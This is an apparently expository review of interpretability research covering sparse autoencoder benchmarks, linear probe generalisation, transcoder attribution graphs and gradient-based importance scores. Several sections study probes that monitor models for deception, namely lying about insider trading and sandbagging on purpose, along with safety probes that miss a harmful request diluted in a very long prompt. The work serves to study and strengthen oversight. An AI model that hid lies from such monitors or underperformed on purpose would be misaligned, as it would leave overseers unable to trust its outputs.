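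SAEBench's test of spurious correlation removal is an automated version of SHIFT. It measures how much of the accuracy gap between the biased probe and one trained on balanced data is closed by turning off latents. If the biased probe is 60 per cent accurate and the other is 90 per cent accurate, raising the biased probe to 75 per cent gives a score of 0.5. On a Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 latents, Chanin measured 0.17 with ten latents turned off and 0.35 with fifty. Most of the gap therefore remained, although the faults in the test make these scores a poor guide to how well SHIFT works. A person who chooses latents carefully might do better than an automatic rule that always removes the same number.

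### Whether researchers gave up on SAEs too soon

Results like these have led some researchers to conclude that SAEs don't work. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks, although it released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso calls this an overcorrection. He accepts that SAEs explain only about 80 per cent of the variance and says they did not help his research. But he argues that many latents are interpretable, that some predict simple concepts well, and that the designs could be improved, for example by letting the encoder use earlier tokens to decide which latents should fire. Garriga-Alonso also helped create the artificial data in Chanin's audit. His case depends partly on future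 progress, which present results can neither confirm nor rule out.

Heap and others found in 2025 that SAEs for trained and untrained language models got similar automated interpretability scores. Garriga-Alonso attributes this negative result to the automatic descriptions, which he expects to improve as language models do. The "green" latents support him to the extent that the usual descriptions leave out important information. But better descriptions would not explain why random dictionaries do so well at sparse probing, which uses no descriptions.

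A poor result is also easier to attribute to the dictionary in some practical tests than in others. The original steering benchmark depended on automatic descriptions, so a poor score could come from the dictionary, a wrong description or a bad choice of latent. Jørgensen and Hansen's improvement suggests that the last two mattered a lot. Kantamneni and colleagues chose latents using labelled examples, so wrong descriptions can't explain their main result. Their rule for choosing latents may have missed some useful ones, but the living-room latent would have failed in French however they had chosen it.

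Researchers could test how much of the remaining gap comes from the dictionary by training a probe on every latent, with enough labelled data to use them. If this probe still did worse than an ordinary probe, the dictionary would have lost information or made it harder to read. If the two did equally well, the main problem would be finding the right latents, which better labelling and selection could solve without a better dictionary.

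## Probes that fail on new data or read what the model does not use

Ordinary probes beat dictionaries at detecting most named concepts, but a probe can separate its training classes almost perfectly and then do little better than chance on text from another source. It can also reliably detect a property that has no effect on the model's output. More varied training data fixes much of the first problem, but however good the probe is, it takes an experiment on the model to find out whether the model uses the property.

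### A deception probe tested on other kinds of lie

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear probe to detect deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 172 deceptive and 59 honest answers from role-play scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie. They tested the probe on three other datasets. In Insider Trading Report, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden its insider trading, and someone asks it to confirm that it used no inside information. In Sandbagging, it has instructions to do some tasks badly on purpose.

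The role-play probe had an AUC of 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm, 0.706 on Insider Trading Report and 0.606 on Sandbagging, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on the test datasets reached 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading sets and 0.869 on Sandbagging. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect most of the lies, but the role-play probe learned a direction that missed much of it.

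### Why more of the same data does not help

The role-play probe relied heavily on one component of the activations that separates denials from admissions. That component depends largely on the explicit word "No", and a cue like that can accompany lying in one dataset but not in another.

Suppose every lie in a training set begins with "No" and every honest answer with "Yes". Suppose also that the activation has two entries. The first is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer, and the second is 3 for "No" and 0 for "Yes". Every lie then has the activation (1, 3), and every honest answer has (0, 0). A probe can separate them perfectly using either entry alone. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, and the smallest weights that give every lie a score of 1 are (0.1, 0.3).

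On new data, a lie that begins with "Yes" is (1, 0) and scores 0.1, while an honest "No" is (0, 3) and scores 0.9, so the probe always ranks the honest answer above the lie. Adding any number of training examples of the original two kinds would leave the weights unchanged, but adding one lie that begins with "Yes" would correct them, because only the weights (1, 0) give both kinds of lie a score of 1.

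Real activations are noisy and have thousands of entries, so one example won't be enough in practice. But the best solution to the training objective still has the flaw, which makes it an objective failure as long as the data keep the same form. Adding examples that separate the two properties changes what the objective rewards.

### A small set of directions that transfers

Yoo and Skapars looked for a part of the activations in which training on role-play data would produce a better probe. They computed the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary most. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added the one that most improved the probe's AUC on the test dataset. They always fit the probe's weights to role-play labels, so the test dataset influenced only the choice of components.

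With about 15 components, the AUC rose to 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on those datasets. This search is an oracle because it uses labelled examples of lies that would be new to a real monitor. Yoo and Skapars evaluated each choice on held-out examples, but a user without the labels couldn't make that choice. They call the result an upper bound on what a good choice could achieve, though it is not a strict one, because a search that adds one component at a time can miss the best combination.

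Simpler rules found worse components. The components with the most variance did much worse on both of these datasets, and the ones that the role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full probe. Components that best separated the classes in the test data worked well on Insider Trading Report, but on Sandbagging they did worse than chance with role-play weights, probably because some components separate lies from honest answers in both datasets but in opposite directions.

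A language model did better without any test data. For each component, GPT-5-mini received the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the direction would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The highest rating was 6, and Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on the 19 components that received it in both of two runs. The AUC rose to 0.881 on Insider Trading Report, 78 per cent of the way to the oracle, but only to 0.662 on Sandbagging, 25 per cent of the way.

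The judge tended to choose abstract contrasts, such as deflecting a question versus giving details, over contrasts of topic, such as medical leave versus project updates. Five components were useful to the oracle on more than one dataset, and three of them were among the 19 the judge chose. A random choice of 19 would include at least three of the five about one time in 20. The medical-leave component was one of the five, so the judge rejected at least one direction that helped. These results come from one model and one training dataset.

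### Variety in the training data

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of true and false claim: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but had an AUC of only about 0.55 on two other kinds of lie. One was sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement violates the user's expectation and counts as a lie. A probe trained on these reversed labels had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary claims, as expected if it partly tracked literal truth.

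A probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well on each kind as the best probe for that kind. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) had concluded from widespread transfer failures that truth has a separate direction in each task. Ying and colleagues reply that a failed transfer shows only that training on one task did not find a shared direction. Their joint probe supports this reply, because it could not have worked on every kind unless a single direction worked for all of them.

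The joint probe was trained on every kind of lie in the test, so its results are weaker evidence about lies that nobody has thought to include. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade a broadly trained detector. They explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer between datasets using the angles between probe directions, after giving less weight to dimensions in which the test activations barely vary. But this calculation needs a probe trained on the new dataset, so it can't predict which unfamiliar data will make a probe fail.

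Studies that hold out whole datasets measure transfer more fairly. According to Ying and colleagues' summary of *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), probes trained on one dataset lost about 25 per cent in accuracy on unfamiliar data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes for intent on 28 datasets at a time and tested them on the 29th. The best design had a mean AUC of 0.998 on familiar data and 0.918 on the held-out datasets that contained both classes, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from 0.2 to 8.2 per cent. The paper attributes this to correlations between intent and superficial traits of each dataset, which lead the probes to learn a mixture of the two. Adding datasets removes some of these correlations but can introduce others.

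A probe's training text can also have a different author from the text it monitors in real use. Natural examples of deception are scarce, so researchers often use answers written by people or by another model and record the monitored model's activations as it processes them. Kirch and colleagues (2026) studied how such data affects probes' generalisation. Yoo and Skapars cite them for the finding that probes that score well on familiar data can be unreliable on other data. Ying and colleagues avoided this mismatch in their sycophancy dataset by using the model's own answers.

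### More labels and larger models

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) measures how probe error (1 minus the AUC) changes with model size and the number of labels. Its six datasets have up to a million labels each and cover truth, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Each dataset consists of pairs that are identical except for the words that decide the label, such as a true statement and the same statement with a false answer. This removes many coincidences of the "No" kind.

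For a model with N billion parameters and D labels, one formula fits the results reasonably well:

E = F + (0.5 − F) × B / (B + D√N), where F = A N^(−α)

The error starts at 0.5, which is chance, and falls towards F as labels accumulate. For truth in the Qwen2.5 models, with a probe that scores every token from all layers, A is 0.147, α is 0.216 and B is 3,427. The formula then gives these errors:

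| Labels | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The measured errors typically differ from the formula's predictions by about 0.03. For the two larger models, going from 100,000 to a million labels barely reduces the error. Lowering F requires a larger model. Halving it takes a model about 25 times as large for truth and about five times as large for harmful requests, where α is 0.412. Larger models probably help with truth partly because they contain more facts, and a probe can't find a fact that the model lacks.

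The best probe design also depends on the number of labels. On the 32-billion-parameter model, a simple probe on the last token did better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the all-layer probe did better with more. Wu and Wei's laws, fitted to the smaller models in a family, predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72 per cent of cases.

These forecasts apply to test examples generated the same way as the training examples. The truth dataset provides a mild test of transfer because its test set covers relations left out of training, such as who is married to whom. But every statement still comes from one database and follows a short template. The laws can't forecast performance on kinds of lies that this method doesn't generate.

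Other studies also find that larger models help on familiar data. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on 67 grammar datasets and found that the share of successful probes rose from 13 per cent for a model with 14 million parameters to 94 per cent for one with 14 billion. The benefit may not carry over to new data. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language learners' proficiency had an average agreement score of 0.587 on familiar collections of texts and 0.379 on new ones. Probes on larger models generally scored higher on familiar texts, but accuracy fell unexpectedly on new ones.

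### Choices that matter only on new data

Some design choices hardly affect a probe's score on familiar data but matter a great deal elsewhere. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers are correct. A score of 1 means that a probe ranks the answers as well as possible, and 0 is chance. These results are for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, with the same number of training examples in every row:

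| Training data | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Mixture of other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

A poor choice of layer to probe lowers the score by 0.09 on familiar data and by up to 0.49 on new data. Averaging the activations over the whole answer, instead of using only its last token, made almost no difference on familiar data (0.58 against 0.57, averaged over two models), but raised the score from 0.09 to 0.25 on a different task. Adding layers to the probe made little difference, although linear probes sometimes transferred worse. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE-based probes don't solve the problem either.

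Even the best of these choices scored lower than a simple baseline, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, which scored 0.57 in every row without any training. For long answers, this baseline was no better than chance, but the middle-layer probe also fell from 0.32 on familiar data to between 0.03 and 0.12 on new data.

Training on two or four times as many examples led to similar findings. Linear probes trained separately on each dataset still worked well, so the activations still contained information about correctness. But the relation between the activations and correctness had changed, and extra examples from the old dataset don't teach a probe the new relation.

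### Long prompts and misplaced thresholds

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into a similar problem when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, but users can submit prompts of up to a million tokens.

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens misses a short harmful request in a very long prompt because the harmless tokens dominate the average. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 10 and every other token scores −1. A 100-token request in a 200-token prompt gives an average of 4.5, but in a 900,000-token prompt it gives almost exactly −1. Taking the highest score instead would catch the request, but it would also increase false alarms, because a long prompt has more chances to contain a harmless token that scores high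 by accident.

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (learned weights for tokens) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token score | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but took 22 times the resources. The probe that uses the ten-token window with the highest weighted average did almost as well without training on any long prompts. Its designers knew how the new data would differ and could build the probe to suit. They had less success with conversations that become harmful over several turns. The ten-token probe missed 26 per cent of those, even though it was trained on some, while a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14 per cent.

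Some transfer failures are easier to repair because only the probe's alarm threshold is wrong. For example, a probe might score harmful prompts above 2 and harmless ones below 2 in training, but 5 to 6 and 3 to 4 on a new dataset. The AUC is still perfect, but with the threshold at 2, every harmless prompt triggers an alarm. *Latent Undertow* reports held-out datasets on which all five of its probe designs did very badly, with accuracy below 3 per cent on one of them, and attributes this to a drift in the scale of the scores.

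*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also found that thresholds need recalibration on each new dataset. Changing the model caused less trouble, since in four model families, probes trained on a base model had similar accuracy on versions later trained to follow instructions or to imitate a reasoning model. The paper recommends comparing every probe with a classifier that sees only the text. The probes clearly outperformed such a classifier on one test set, but their advantage was much weaker on another.

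### Why a good probe does not establish use

Suppose a probe finds a direction for some property at layer 20 in two networks that are identical up to that layer, but only one network's later layers use the direction. If the labels describe the input text, every probe at layer 20 gives the same results for both networks, whatever its design or training data. Probe accuracy therefore cannot establish whether a network uses the property. An intervention avoids this limit because its effect also depends on the later layers.

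Early critics of probes asked instead whether the network represents the property at all or the probe learns it from scratch. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to distinguish the two. They gave each word an arbitrary label, so a probe could predict the labels only by memorising them. If a probe is 95 per cent accurate on parts of speech and 90 per cent accurate on the arbitrary labels, its high score is due in large part to its capacity to memorise. If it is only 60 per cent accurate on the arbitrary labels, its score on parts of speech is better evidence that the network represents them.

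Researchers still use such controls. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trains comparison probes on random labels or random embeddings. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) sets a stricter standard for claiming that a model encodes the direction of cause and effect. A probe must recover the right answer, give the opposite answer when a minimal change to the text reverses the evidence, and clearly beat both a sham probe and a random direction. This standard rules out many coincidences of wording, but it doesn't test whether the model uses what the probe finds.

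In 2021, Ravichander and colleagues found that networks encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require, so a probe can succeed on information that is irrelevant to the task. That same year, Elazar and colleagues directly tested whether networks use the properties that probes detect, with a method they called amnesic probing, which *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this to erase the property. They then measured how the network's behaviour changed and compared that with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. They found that how well a probe could detect a property was a poor guide to how much the network depended on it.

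### Removing what a probe detects

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a finer version of this test to a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Earlier work had already shown that the probe's direction as a whole affects behaviour, so they asked which parts of it matter. They ranked the 16,384 latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary by how closely each aligns with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to small changes in each. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

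Removing 16 latents that ranked highly on both lists reversed 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 reversed 27 per cent. Removing latents that ranked highly only for the probe reversed 6 per cent, and removing random ones reversed 1 per cent. Removing the probe-only latents changed the probe's score much more than removing the shared ones did, so the probe-only latents were active but had little effect on the answer. The model continued to answer "True" or "False" throughout, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the reversals.

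The contrast follows partly from the definition of "shared", because a latent had to affect the output to count as shared. It was also smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Intervening on shared latents then reversed 12.2 per cent of answers, compared with 8.5 per cent for probe-only latents. Both sets still had a much larger effect than random latents. The intervention did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True", which is consistent with removing evidence for "True".

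Ying and colleagues found a similar gap for whole directions. They added truth directions to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how the odds of the right answer over a wrong one changed on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth multiplied these odds by about 1.05 on average, while the general direction, which a probe can read across all kinds, multiplied them by about 0.93. These effects are small, and the test may have put the general direction at a disadvantage, because that direction includes variation related to sycophancy and the questions were purely factual.

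A direction that has little effect on the model's behaviour can still be good enough for monitoring. A probe can flag lies by detecting a by-product that reliably accompanies them, whether or not the model uses that by-product. For this purpose, the relevant tests are those on new data, and they need repeating when the model changes. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary claims had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in a 70-billion-parameter base model, but only 0.62 after developers had trained it as a chat assistant. Using a direction to steer the model or explain its answers depends on the stronger claim that the direction affects behaviour. Shi and colleagues argue that this claim needs an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

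### Readable in one place, used in another

Information can be readable in one layer of a network and affect the output in another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the activations that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts with ones from another image did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. A researcher who chose the layer where probes were most accurate would therefore have made an intervention that did not change the answer.

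An intervention with no effect is also ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, or the probes may have missed a part that a nonlinear readout could recover. When there is an effect, it may come from something else the intervention changed, so comparisons with random directions matter.

Sometimes a model has the right information but fails to use it. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied errors in which a model mixes up which item in a prompt belongs with which. A probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models tested, even with unfamiliar vocabulary, unfamiliar distracting text or a different amount of interference. The paper then moved the activation towards the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's. This raised accuracy in all eight models tested this way, without using the correct answers. The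 later layers can therefore respond to the probe's direction, but this doesn't establish that they rely on it when the model answers correctly. Removing the direction on those questions would test that.

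## Attribution graphs and importance scores

Attribution methods try to identify what a network uses to produce its output, which probes don't show. Attribution graphs map the steps from a prompt to an answer, and importance scores give each part of the network a single number. Better methods have made both more accurate. But graphs can still show steps that the network doesn't take, and a single number for each part can't describe how the parts act together.

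### How a transcoder replaces a layer

Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each token with a set of neurons. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

An SAE breaks an activation into parts but doesn't show how the network computed it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses a different kind of dictionary, the transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Like an SAE, a transcoder has an encoder, a sparse code and a decoder.

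Transcoders make it easier to trace causes through the layer. Normally, an earlier latent's effect on a later one depends on how the neurons in between respond to everything else in their input. When a transcoder replaces those neurons, each active latent adds a fixed direction, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, and a later latent's encoder takes a weighted sum of the stream. If the earlier latent has an activation of 4 and the weight between the two is 0.5, it adds 2 to that sum.

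Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent takes its input at one layer and adds to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. The prediction for the third MLP, for example, is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where a₁ holds the activations of the latents at layer 1 and D₁₃ holds the directions that those latents add at layer 3. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest versions had 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

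When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model at once, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. They had left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident. Errors accumulate because an error in one layer changes the input to the next.

### Building a graph for one prompt

To explain a particular answer, the researchers correct these errors for one prompt and then trace the computation:

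1. They run the original model and record its activations, its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier token) and the numbers by which it divides activations to normalise their size.
2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder and add back whatever it missed at each layer and token. Each of these corrections is an error node.
3. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalising numbers at their recorded values, which makes every direct effect of one latent on another linear.
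4. For the output and each active latent, they calculate how much each earlier latent, prompt token and error node contributes.
5. They remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output, which typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the errors are specific to the input, so the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on that prompt.

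*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated latents for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate Texas step because they made the change in the original model.

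Error nodes have no inputs, so tracing stops when it reaches one. Suppose a Texas latent has a reading of 10, of which 6 comes from Dallas latents, 2 from the word "state" and 2 from error nodes. The graph then leaves a fifth of that reading unexplained.

### Why shorter paths raise the replacement score

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of errors. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The Texas latent on its own would score 0.8. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines both scores in much the same way for graphs of grouped latents.

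Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with per-layer ones, which each predict a single MLP's output. Both sets had 10 million latents:

| | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |

Completeness hardly changed, while replacement rose by almost two-thirds. Shorter paths can explain most of the rise in replacement. If each step back has a 78 per cent chance of avoiding an error node, the chance of avoiding one for 3.7 steps is 0.78^3.7, or about 0.40. With an 80 per cent chance and 2.3 steps, it is about 0.60. Both are close to the measured replacement scores. Shortening the path to 2.3 steps while keeping the per-layer completeness of 0.78 raises the result from 0.40 to 0.56.

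This calculation is rough because real steps differ in how much error they involve. The scores and path lengths appear beside example graphs for two different prompts, and it is unclear whether they are averages. Transcoders with the same number of latents can also take different amounts of compute to train, because a cross-layer latent needs a separate direction for every layer it adds to. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found cross-layer transcoders better on some measures and comparable on others.

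The paths are shorter largely because cross-layer latents combine repeated steps. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a signal from an early layer fades relative to the rest unless later layers amplify it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer graph reduces to latents in the first layer. Combining the steps also avoids a practical problem with per-layer transcoders, where one missing latent in such a chain breaks the whole path.

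### What larger transcoders improve

Increasing the number of latents improved both scores, with returns that Ameisen and colleagues describe as large but diminishing. Changing from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders helped more. Larger transcoders also had lower reconstruction error, but the largest one for Haiku still had an error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model's transcoder, which had a third as many latents.

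Small errors compound over the steps of a path. By the same rough calculation, a replacement score of 0.9 with paths of 2.3 steps requires a completeness of about 0.955, so the share of input from error nodes would have to fall from 20 per cent to below 5 per cent. That would be difficult if transcoder error resembles SAE error, part of which barely shrinks as dictionaries grow.

*CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports higher scores than the earlier work, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Its transcoders explain only 70 to 80 per cent of the variance. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model explained more but had lower graph scores, so the increase may be due more to differences in models and prompts than to better transcoders. The example prompt in *CLT-Forge*, 'The opposite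 of "large" is', is easier than the random text in the earlier tests.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that skip transcoders, which add a linear path from input to output, offer a better trade-off between interpretability and damage to the model's predictions than SAEs do.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a judgement about one transcoder and one model, so it can't show whether that share rises with better training. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

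Some of the failures come from reconstruction error. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled letters, it refused. They couldn't trace the refusal to its source because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes. A transcoder trained on more text of this kind might do better.

Other failures come from the way researchers build the graph. When a user asks which year the Second World War ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to latents for text that follows "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. That information affects the answer through the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. Adding latents to the transcoder would not help, and a graph that explained attention would need a new kind of node or connection. Graphs also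 leave out inactive latents, so they don't show that a model sometimes answers a question because its "can't answer" latents have been suppressed.

More latents can make a graph harder to read. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them. Latents became more specific as the transcoder grew, just like when SAEs split concepts. The researchers grouped related latents by hand, which takes time and loses detail.

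### Steps that the network does not take

An attribution graph can have no error nodes and still be wrong about the mechanism. Suppose a network's first MLP computes u, which is 1 if a and b are both 1, and its second MLP computes v, which is 1 if u and c are both 1. A cross-layer transcoder needs a latent for u to reproduce the first MLP's output. But it can supply the second MLP's output with another first-layer latent, one that is active when a, b and c are all 1. This transcoder reproduces both outputs exactly, with the same number of active latents as a faithful one. Yet its graph shows no effect of u on v, even though removing u from the network also removes v.

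*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found this kind of error in an artificial Boolean model whose computation was known. The transcoders represented multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits that still matched the model's behaviour.

The sparsity penalty can encourage a cross-layer transcoder to leave out steps that the network takes. If three layers in a row amplify the same signal, a faithful description needs three active latents, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one. Under the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use, the single latent always incurs a smaller penalty. To the extent that the penalty causes the omissions, they are a failure of the training objective, and part of the gain in replacement score may come from them. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other,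 which the cross-layer graph does not show. Ameisen and colleagues say that the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to the extent that this happens in the model itself.

Per-layer transcoders can't skip layers, but they too can compute the right output in the wrong way. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread illustrates this with a network that calculates the absolute value of each entry in its input, using two neurons per entry. A faithful transcoder would activate ten latents for an input with ten non-zero entries. If that input occurs often enough in the training data, the transcoder can lower its sparsity penalty by using a single latent that recognises the input and outputs a memorised answer, even though the network calculates the answer.

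The direct way to check a graph is to change something in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues did this on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a latent's influence on later latents in the graph and the measured effect of removing it. Part of this agreement is guaranteed, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one latent on another must largely match the graph. The informative part of the test is the comparison of effects further along the path.

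Those matched less well. The researchers also made the same changes in the original model and in its corrected replacement, and compared the results layer by layer. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. Larger transcoders were slightly worse at matching the direction of the effects and clearly worse at matching their size, even though they reconstructed activations better. The researchers suspect that frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. Neither reconstruction error nor the two graph scores would reveal that larger transcoders match the effects less well.

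### Where gradients go wrong

Importance scores are cheaper, and they can be enough for someone who only wants to know which parts matter. Activation patching, which swaps in one activation from another prompt as in the example of France and Italy, requires a separate run for each part. Attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate, covers every part at once with one run on each prompt and one backward pass:

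estimated effect = (new activation − original activation) × gradient of the output at the original activation

When the output doesn't change linearly, the estimate can be too low or too high. Take y = min(x, 1), which rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises y by 1. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. The gradient at x = 0 is 1, which gives an estimated effect of 2.

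Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, fixes this by averaging the gradient along the way:

score = (x − x₀) × average gradient between x₀ and x

Here the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the true effect. In practice, researchers calculate the gradient at a limited number of points, often ten, which requires one backward pass per point and leaves some error.

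### How far RelP improves attribution patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar improvement from one backward pass. RelP (relevance patching) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing an output among its inputs. For a neuron's activation function, the coefficient is the ratio of output to input, which is held constant. In the example, y/x is ½ at x = 2, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1.

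This works because y is zero when x is zero. When x falls from 2 to 1, the same rule predicts that y falls by ½, but y doesn't change. RelP is therefore still an approximation. It also freezes the normalising numbers, as attribution graphs do. When two signals are multiplied, it splits the credit equally between them.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both methods on 100 pairs of prompts in which a model must work out who receives an object, as in the task about Mary and John. They measured how well each method's estimates correlated with the results of activation patching:

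| | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, RelP | Residual stream, attribution patching | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

RelP greatly improves the estimates for GPT-2 Large, but those for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the study, are still poor. Their correlation of 0.62 with the measured effects means that RelP accounts for only about 39 per cent of the variance. In all three model families with more than one size, RelP's correlation for the residual stream was lower in the larger models. These results all come from one task, so they don't establish a general trend, but they are a reason not to assume that RelP will work equally well on much larger models. Gains for attention layers were mostly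 small.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found RelP and integrated gradients about equally good at identifying the SAE latents that matter for grammatical agreement in Pythia-70M. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found RelP better than integrated gradients in almost all settings on Llama 3.1 8B, including circuits made of neurons, although RelP used one backward pass and integrated gradients used ten. RelP did not help with SAEs trained on the residual stream.

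Like a training failure, the gradient error goes away with more computation. A researcher who doubts an estimate can run the replacement and measure its effect.

### When either of two causes is enough

Removing one part at a time can miss the effect of a combination, even when each measurement is exact. If y = max(a, b) and a and b are both 1, setting either to 0 leaves y at 1, so each gets a score of zero. Setting both to 0 lowers y to 0, so together they account for the whole output.

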